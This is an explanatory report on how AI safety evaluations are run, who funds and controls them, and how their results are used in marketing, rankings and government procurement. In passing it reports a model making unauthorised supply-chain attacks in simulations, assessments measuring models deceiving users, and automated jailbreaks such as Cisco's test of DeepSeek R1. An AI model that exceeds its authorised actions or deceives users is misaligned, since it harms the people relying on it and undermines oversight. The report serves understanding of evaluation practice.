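# Independence and incentives in safety evaluations used to sell and buy AI systems

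## Safety evaluation results and who produces them

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can cause a specified harm, or whether someone can make it do so. A test might measure how much a chatbot helps an amateur who wants to grow a dangerous virus, or how easily a fraudster can get a bank's assistant to release account details. The companies that build AI models, called developers, run these tests before a launch and publish results in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, also test developers' models or practices. They mostly do so with the developer's cooperation, as safety testing depends on companies volunteering to work with them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

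Test scores feed into procurement guidelines and public policy debate, according to *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025). Few of the people who use these scores could repeat a test themselves, so they must trust the many choices the evaluator made. Often the evaluator is selling the product or depends on the seller for access to it.

### Kinds of test

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models. The items can be multiple-choice questions, or open-ended tasks that a second language model grades against a marking scheme. Benchmarks take little effort to run and can be repeated. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, reported in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that a light automated round of testing took it a few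 days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. It also warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, partly because they do not resemble real use. A model that saw the test items in training may also score higher than it would on fresh ones, a problem known as contamination. NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes, advises in *Best Practice* (2026) keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk.

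In red teaming, people play the attacker. Experts at the AI Security Institute may follow a scenario with fixed steps, such as the stages of a particular crime, and see how much the model helps with each, or they may start from a broad goal ("make a lot of money") and explore. Red teaming tests a narrower range of behaviour than a benchmark but in more depth, and the institute usually runs each scenario only once. The outcome also depends heavily on the testers' skill and inventiveness, so an attack may fail because the attacker was weak rather than because the safeguard was strong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges this dependence on testers in its account of third-party assessment.

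An assessment of a company's practices looks at the developer as well as the model. A guest on a Lawfare podcast called one version a governance audit, which examines how a company and its staff operate. Reviewers may trace the reasoning from test results to the decision to release, or check who had the power to stop a launch. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, would have auditors ask whether a sufficiently powerful decision-maker who is not involved in developing the system reviews it. Such an assessment can catch a company that ignores its own bad results, which no benchmark will do. But reviewers who read only documents learn how the company designed its safeguards to work, and may miss how they work under stress.

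### The two commonest numbers

Attack success rate measures how often attempts to make a system misbehave succeed, so lower is better. If a tester sends the bank's assistant 200 messages, each written to extract another customer's details, and 12 of them work, the attack success rate is 6%.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. The same tester sends 500 ordinary questions, including some that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a standing order. The assistant declines 40, so its over-refusal rate is 8%. A buyer learns fairly little from an attack success rate reported without an over-refusal rate, because an assistant that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be worthless to the bank.

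### The path from test to sales claim

AI developers can influence both which test results are published and what outside assessors test. Public benchmarks are plentiful, so a developer could run ten and publish only the four best scores. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Shared priorities may well save scarce evaluators some wasted effort, but they also let the company being evaluated help decide what is tested.

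The choice of model version matters just as much. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it gives outside assessors early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model before release, and has supplied versions with and without safety mitigations for biology and cybersecurity tests. Testing these versions is sensible for finding out what the model could do if misused. But the bank buys a finished model with filters, tools and its own customer data attached, and in February 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that best practice for evaluating whole systems was not yet settled. A seller can exploit the difference between versions by letting buyers assume that a result for one applies to another.

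Results also depend on the test's settings. The 6% in the bank example is a rate per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent 6% chance, an attacker with ten tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. A developer could truthfully report either figure. Settings also affect tests of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators usually cap the computing power an AI agent may use. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap changes the capability they measure. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute advised reading any cyber-risk result together with the compute budget behind it. The cheaper test is thus also more likely to make a model look harmless, which gives whoever is paying two incentives to choose it. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who adjust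 prompts or scoring during testing record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the result.

Both developers and outside evaluators often have to test a model under the pressure of a launch date. The AI Security Institute's most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks, and a company may not want to delay a release that long. In 2024, the institute responded with a form of preregistration. Its staff design, review and approve the experiments, and draft the report of results, before they start work on the new model. Although this doesn't give them more time, it protects quality under time pressure and makes it harder to settle on a flattering analysis afterwards.

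OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published require them to get written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Constantin reported that OpenAI's 2026 principles also ask for time to fix problems before the findings are published. Some of these restrictions are justified, because a report that describes a working attack on a live product helps attackers. But embarrassing findings go through the same approval as dangerous ones, and readers of the final report cannot see what the developer asked the assessor to change.

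Last, someone, usually the developer, summarizes the result for buyers. The published excerpts give the assessor no matching right to approve OpenAI's summary. "Twelve of 200 attacks succeeded" can become "blocks 94% of attacks", then "independently tested against data theft", each a little further from what the test found. Real results can also be quoted selectively. In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. It also acknowledged that every system the institute had tested remained open to some form of bypass. Both statements are accurate, but a sales team would probably quote only the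 first.

### Four sources of results

Results reach the public from four kinds of tester:

- The developer itself. OpenAI evaluates its own models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks.
- A commissioned evaluator, which the developer engages and pays. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, which offers compensation to all its outside assessors.
- An unpaid outside evaluator. METR, a Californian nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations.
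- A government institute. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Outsiders cannot always tell a commissioned evaluator from an unpaid one. OpenAI wrote that some assessors decline its money but did not name them, so the Irregular example shows only that OpenAI offered payment. The company also counts free or subsidised use of its models as compensation. An evaluator that refuses a fee but accepts credits to run its tests could therefore consider itself unpaid while OpenAI counts it as paid. OpenAI added that no payment depends on the result.

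### Four parts of independence

People who call an evaluator independent may mean any of four things. The first is funding, meaning who pays for the work and whether they could stop. The second is ownership and staff, meaning who controls the organisation, where its people used to work and what loyalties they hold. The third is control of the text, meaning who can delay, cut or block a report. The fourth is access, meaning whether the evaluator can reach the model, the data and the developer's employees without relying on the developer's goodwill. An evaluator may be strong in one of these areas and weak in another. A conflict of interest, which is a tie that could sway an evaluator's judgement or reasonably appear to, can arise in any of them.

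The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a government department, so no developer owns it. However, it has no legal power to compel companies to share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute also tests systems after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, but by then the launch claims are already in circulation. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and it has measured the hacking abilities of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

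A developer's internal auditors can see nearly everything, but they work for the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that keeping audits in-house reduces the security risk of sharing secrets but raises greater concerns about independence than using outsiders. NTIA made much the same point in 2024, noting that insiders have access to the relevant material but may be more forgiving. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, are an attempt to combine access with independence. OpenAI announced a pilot with staff from four organisations in November 2026, which many researchers found disappointing, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

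Declining a developer's fee does not give an evaluator control over its report. OpenAI says it requires third-party assessors to accept confidentiality and review, and it mentions no exception for those who decline compensation. An evaluator funded entirely by donations could still need the developer's written approval to publish its findings on an unreleased model. In principle, a developer could also pay for a test and give up any right to alter the report.

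Staff ties are harder to judge because they can bias an evaluator in more than one direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, TIME reported. She also described herself as one of the company's most openly critical employees, so sceptics might suspect her of either loyalty or resentment towards it. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Critics presumably suspect these evaluators of finding too much danger, a concern that no rule about developers' money would address. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 is one attempt to set minimum operating conditions for independent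 evaluation.

### Whether a test can certify a system as safe

Even an evaluator with all four kinds of independence would be limited by the state of the science. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute judged the field "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning that a test could not show with confidence that a particular system is safe. It valued outside testing for other reasons, including checking companies' claims and pushing developers to improve.

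The institute probably still thinks, two years later, that a test cannot certify safety. The evidence is indirect, but a body that still places formal standards in the future is unlikely to think otherwise. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the first best-practice guidance from the network of institutes it coordinates, which was finished in July 2026. The announcement does not mention certification. The guidance covers existing automated tests but leaves out red teaming, the testing of AI agents, and the interpretation of results, which a certificate would require. In October the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that it hoped to help establish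 best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards".

OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart use different tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Companies that want to avoid failing a test have a reason to make this complaint, but common standards are lacking, and the Frontier Model Forum says that this makes results hard to compare. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks, as something to aspire to. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

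## How safety results are used to sell AI systems

Developers who sell a model on its safety can mostly choose their own comparisons, because no common standard specifies which tests to report. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers who published safety results generally picked a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Reporting of capability results, such as coding or reasoning, was already fairly standardised.

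A benchmarking firm, a campaigning nonprofit, an industry consortium and several security companies have since tried to make safety as easy to compare by publishing scores or grades. Most of them stand to gain from the attention.

### Launch posts and system cards

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model outscored competitors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all benchmarks, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its main safety claim was more modest. Anthropic's launch post reported a low level of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model, in an automated alignment assessment. The level was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. The result was for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and Anthropic inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly.

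A customer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI learns little from that result. Anthropic designed and ran the assessment, and "similar to Opus 4.8" reassures only people who already trusted Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 also passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a copy of a model on its answers) to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A test of the finished product in those areas is therefore partly a test of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company had used internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing.

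Anthropic hedged more in the system card. It treated Mythos 5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but judged it short of the threshold for novel ones, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On the automation of AI research, it wrote that METR's external testing was consistent with its own conclusion that the model remained well below Anthropic's engineers. This is Anthropic's description of METR's work, and readers have to look elsewhere for METR's own conclusions.

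In the system card for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. No sales team would have asked for this statement, which is evidence that system cards are not merely advertising. But the card is more than 200 pages long, and most customers probably never open it.

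Some results in a system card can serve as both a warning and a sales pitch. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and its sibling Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. A regulator may see this as a reason for tighter safeguards, while a company may see it as a reason to buy the model to find security flaws in its own software.

Customers can use outside trackers to compare rival systems directly. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that writes its own test items, keeps them private to avoid contamination, and promises to publish every result. In the tracker's reports from November 2026, jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra within one attempt, against 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI could fairly advertise its safeguards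 as failing a quarter as often. But if attempts were independent, at least one in a series of ten would succeed about 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% against Gemini 4 Neon, a ratio closer to one in three and therefore less useful for selling OpenAI's model.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit, ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them reliably. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to defeat. Neither tracker ranks Google ahead of OpenAI on misuse safeguards, but they tested different models by different methods, so their agreement is only weak evidence about the companies.

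Companies that sell other developers' models use safety rankings too. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced that Microsoft was adding a leaderboard of the "safest models" to its model catalogue, along with a chart of the trade-off between safety and quality. Microsoft earns money whichever model a customer picks, so it has less reason than a developer to favour one model, but it still has a reason to make customers comfortable buying one.

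### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm based in San Francisco, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents the index as a way to help users and decision-makers choose models.

Artificial Analysis first chose which harms to test. Its taxonomy of risks to businesses has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index draws on only two, covering offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The firm deliberately started with harms that almost everyone condemns and left for later those where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This avoids many arguments about what a model should refuse, but the bank from the previous section, whose main worry is an assistant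 that releases customers' account details, would learn nothing about that risk from the index. The firm has listed the disclosure of personal data for future versions.

Four of the five tests Artificial Analysis chose are public evaluations: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, which looks for over-refusal. The firm lists each with the suffix "AA", which suggests that it adapted them, so its figures may not match those on other leaderboards. In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues describe 1,010 expert-written prompts (500 of them public), each marked using its own set of four to seven yes-or-no questions. A panel of language models does the marking, according to Scale Labs, and every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart to catch over-refusal. The fifth test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own and checks whether models still refuse when users try common tricks.

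The third step was to run the tests. Artificial Analysis reached closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers had applied. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers. The firm reasons that a motivated attacker would do the same, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. That is a good reason when testing what a criminal could do with each model. The results are less useful to a business, which can add filters to an open-weight model and would then be running something safer than the model Artificial Analysis scored.

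Finally, the firm combines two percentages, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. It uses a mean weighted towards refusals because it considers the harms so serious. The choice of weight can decide which model ranks first. In an invented example, Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 90% and answers 98%. If refusals count double in an ordinary weighted average, both score 92.7. With equal weights, B scores 94 and A scores 89.5. If refusals count triple, A scores 94.3 and B scores 92. Developers of cautious models will therefore prefer a heavier weight on refusals than developers of permissive ones, and both could give reasonable arguments for their choice.

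#### The index's partners

Artificial Analysis developed the taxonomy with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and names 24 other supporters. Industry partners also identified the harms of most concern. Several partners, including AI21, NAVER and NVIDIA, build models, while others, such as CrowdStrike, HiddenLayer and Cisco, are security vendors. Scale, another partner, made FORTRESS. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had similarly launched an index of cyber defence skills with IBM, NVIDIA, Vercel and Collinear AI as launch partners. That index was built from three "partner-contributed and open" benchmarks.

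Partners bring knowledge that a small benchmarking firm lacks, and nothing in the announcement indicates that they could change a score. A company could still influence its results less obviously if it helped choose which harms and tests count, although 26 partners with competing interests would struggle to skew those choices in favor of any one of them.

On the same day, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a suite that builds on its joint risk work with Microsoft and helps companies assess models. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, the suite combines shared definitions of risk, evaluation methods and techniques for further training. A company can use it to choose a model, find its weaknesses, train it further to remove them and test it again. The company can then run the resulting model on NVIDIA's own deployment software. Cisco contributed models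 and tools for jobs such as protecting personal information, and Goodfire is developing monitors that look for harmful intent in a model's internal activity. Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026) reported that NVIDIA presented the suite alongside Nemotron 4, a new family of its own models.

A weak score for an unfiltered open-weight model is therefore useful to some of the index's partners, who sell the missing protection. Even if the score is accurate, the index can help sell closed models, which the firm tests with their filters on, and add-ons for open ones.

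#### How the firm earns its money

Much of Artificial Analysis' data is free to read. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* advertises subscriptions at $417 a month per user, and larger contracts at negotiated prices that include strategy advice and custom benchmarking of models and hardware. AI companies are among the buyers of its private benchmarking, according to Summify's machine-generated summary of an interview with the founders. The firm says its independence policy bars providers from paying for results, changes to the methodology or a listing.

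That policy rules out the crudest forms of corruption, but a developer can still be a valuable customer of the firm that ranks it. The firm also has ties through its investors. The eight backers Artificial Analysis names include Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a partner in the safety index, and Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board. The same page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the organisations that publicly cite the firm. A developer that ranks first can say so in its launch post, and the firm gets free publicity whenever the developer repeats the claim.

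### The Future of Life Institute's grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) grades nine AI developers as companies, rather than grading their models. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, choosing for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averages the grades and keeps each expert's marks confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed.

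The overall results use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025.

| Company | Summer 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) |
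| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded |

The letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C after its score fell by 0.03 points, in an edition that also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. xAI's score fell by half a point, which is harder to dismiss.

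Only four of the 37 indicators are results on safety benchmarks, one of them HELM Safety. All four are in the current harms domain, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C- and Meta a D-, although Meta finished above both overall. The overall grade mostly reflects what a company discloses, promises and plans, so it could easily mislead a buyer who wants to know how a model behaves. For someone deciding whether to trust a company with a dangerous technology, disclosures, promises and plans may well matter more than a benchmark.

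The institute's own views also affect the grades. Of the 37 indicators, one is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The effect of these two indicators on the overall grade is probably small, but the five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the table. Safer companies may have less to hide, or answering may give the experts more to reward, and the grades alone don't show which explanation is right. In a December 2025 release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute had welcomed five companies' first participation in the survey as "a win for transparency".

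Journalists drew different stories from the same grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline began *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, then added that no company had earned above a C+. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened by saying that independent experts considered Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, then contrasted this with the panel's criticism of its military work. The Independent reported the previous edition even more loosely in *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, although the experts had graded companies' practices, not measured which AI did the most harm.

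The company ranked first could truthfully advertise itself as the safest in the ranking without mentioning that its C+ is a poor mark by the institute's own standard, or that no company scored above a D+ for existential safety. This domain covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling much more powerful systems.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium best known for speed tests of AI hardware, launched a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It uses over 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Developers did not see the prompts in advance or have access to the evaluator model that judges the answers. A developer with access to the evaluator could train a chatbot specifically to score well on it.

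AILuminate reports a grade instead of a percentage. In the first version, four of the five grades depended on how a chatbot compared with a reference system made up of good small open models. A chatbot was graded "Very Good" if it gave fewer than half as many unacceptable answers as the reference, "Good" if it gave between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" if it gave up to three times as many, and "Poor" if it gave more than that. The fifth grade, "Excellent", had an absolute threshold of fewer than one unacceptable answer in a thousand.

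Suppose the reference gives an unacceptable answer to 2% of prompts. A chatbot that fails on 200 of 24,000 prompts, or 0.8%, can be advertised as "Very Good". If MLCommons later adopts a better reference that fails on only 0.5%, the same chatbot drops to "Fair" even though it has not changed. Buyers therefore need to know the benchmark version to interpret an AILuminate grade in an advertisement.

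The consortium intends businesses to use the grades when they choose products. In May 2025, its executive director, Rebecca Weiss, said in a press release from MLCommons (2025) that updated grades would help companies adopting chatbots to "better understand and compare risk". Some of the people who write the test have a stake in the results. An earlier release from MLCommons (2025) credits academics from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven, civil society representatives, and technical experts from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm. The main protection against that conflict of interest is keeping the prompts and the evaluator model secret from developers, which depends on the companies' experts not sharing them with colleagues who build models.

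MLCommons also has a product to promote, AILuminate. Its 2024 launch material described AILuminate's rigour as "uncommon in standard academic research". By May 2025 the consortium was also comparing AILuminate favourably with "private benchmarking".

### Tests published by security vendors

Developers usually gain from reassuring safety results, while companies that sell protection for AI systems gain from alarming ones and can publish them without the developer's permission.

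The best-known case followed the release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later Cisco published a blog post, *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models*. Its researchers had randomly selected 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used an automated method to turn them into jailbreaks. All 50 worked, a 100% attack success rate. The post recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails. Cisco had announced AI Defense, a product for protecting companies' AI applications, earlier that month.

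Fifty prompts were enough to support this finding. If the attack's true success rate had been 90%, the chance of 50 successes in a row would have been about half a percent. But the sample was much too small to separate DeepSeek from the next worst model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which failed 96% of the time in the same test, a difference of two prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 86% of the time. The headlines were mostly about DeepSeek, although the attack worked on most of the models Cisco tested. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, failing 26% of the time.

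Later testing supported Cisco's basic result. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated version, R1-0528, and found that it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which has its own reasons to prefer American models, but it does not sell guardrails. Cisco's commercial interest had not led it to a false conclusion about R1. But the large gap between DeepSeek and American models appeared clearly only in the later test, which used newer American models and a different attack.

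Single tests have turned into permanent rankings. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* score models on how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker slips into what a model reads), and on how well they hold up as agents in longer tasks. F5 sells application security, runs the tests with its own red-teaming product, and promises readers a view of "the true cost of secure deployment". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, grades more than 40 models from A to F and planned to update the grades monthly. At launch, each grade drew on at least 200 adversarial prompts, reliability tests and a review of the model's documentation. If 12 of 200 attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 10%, so differences between closely ranked models may be mostly due to chance.

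Vendors sometimes notice risks that general rankings miss. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Snyk, a company that sells security tools to programmers, argues that most security tests rest on the wrong assumption that the attacker is the user. An agent that reads email or code can also meet malicious instructions planted there by someone who never talks to it. This argument also helps Snyk sell its own approach. Snyk also complained that Artificial Analysis' indices had no security component. The two indices launched since September partly answer that complaint. But Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls, where an agent uses its software tools to do harm, as a subject for a future version, so Snyk's main point still applies to the safety index.

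## How safety results are used in purchasing and policy debate

Large buyers can ask sellers for evidence, while ordinary customers have to rely on what sellers publish. The US federal government and California have both issued rules on what AI vendors should tell them, but neither requires vendors to submit a test result from an outside evaluator.

### What US federal agencies must request

The main federal rule is about political bias. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to give agencies instructions for applying the order.

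Agencies must write the two principles into every new tender for a language model and should add them to existing contracts where feasible. National security systems and models under free open-source licences are exempt, although agencies should still check the open-source models before using them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

At a minimum, an agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, the developer's model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers. Any safety scores the agency receives will be in the cards. Vought notes that cards often include benchmark scores, but he does not require any particular benchmark or set a minimum score. If the developer already publishes a system card, the vendor can attach it.

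An agency may decide that it needs more, for instance because the public will use the model. It can then ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, an account of how the vendor ran them, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. One method the memo mentions is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of gun control, then one against it, and compare the two.

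Suppose a vendor tries 200 such pairs, finds clearly unequal treatment in six and reports a bias rate of 3%. Whoever wrote the pairs and decided what counts as "clearly unequal" strongly influenced that figure. Asking for the method helps an agency whose staff can spot a test that was too easy or run it again, but an agency without such staff has to take the 3% on trust.

The vendor's own results are therefore enough at both levels, although the memo doesn't prohibit an agency from also asking for an outside test. Even the vendor's results can be hard to get when an agency buys a model through a reseller, as agencies often do. The reseller may know little about how the developer tested the model, and Vought concedes that what the agency can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

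Payment terms make the paperwork enforceable. Agencies should state that the relevant requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This may also make it easier to sue a vendor that lied.

The memo has little to do with most of the dangers that safety evaluations measure. A model could be even-handed about gun control and still help a criminal break into a hospital's network. The memo mentions red teaming, but only as a way to guard against bias.

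### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, and in 2026 it drafted contract terms for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), included a definition of "American AI Systems". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others complained about how a revised draft treated open-source AI and about its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

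The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The "reasonable efforts" standard is much easier to meet than a requirement for accurate results, because a vendor whose model did badly on an accuracy test could still argue that it had made the required effort.

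In exchange, the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and it can suspend use of the model at any time. In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor therefore shouldn't be able to use its standard terms to block a government test.

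Contractors must also report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, increases its bias, or makes its answers less truthful. Agencies can then learn when their test results may be out of date. But civil servants could use a weakened model for a week before anyone tells them, and the contractor is the first to judge whether a change is material.

The clause gives agencies the right to test but does not require them to, so its value depends on whether they do. It also refers to automated assessments, which the UK's AI Security Institute has warned cannot support strong claims alone. Still, the clause is a bigger step towards independent evidence than anything in M-26-04, because the tester would work for the buyer and would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

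The clause may still change. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", an exception to its normal regulations that remains in effect until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing contracts from which agencies order.

### California's request to vendors

So far, California has mostly asked vendors to describe their own safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) on 30 March. It gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications that would let vendors "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards. The certifications would cover harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material.

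The order does not require a test result from the vendor or anyone else. A vendor could attest (formally state) that it has a policy against generating illegal images, and explain the policy well, without reporting how often its model generates them. The departments could still have recommended a test result, since the list of subjects is open-ended.

The order also binds vendors less than its title might suggest. *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it "legally modest in its ambition" because it asks only for recommendations on certifications that the state may adopt. *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), by the law firm Akin, points out that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. The order gave the departments until 28 July to report to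 the governor but does not require them to publish.

Older California rules already require every written tender to tell bidders to notify the state if they intend to supply generative AI or use it in the work, according to the California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025). The state then assesses the risk of the proposed use. If that assessment and a consultation with the Department of Technology indicate moderate or high risk, the contract must include special provisions, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*. The contract therefore depends on a public official's judgement as well as the vendor's description, but the official judges the risk of the proposed use and may never see the model tested.

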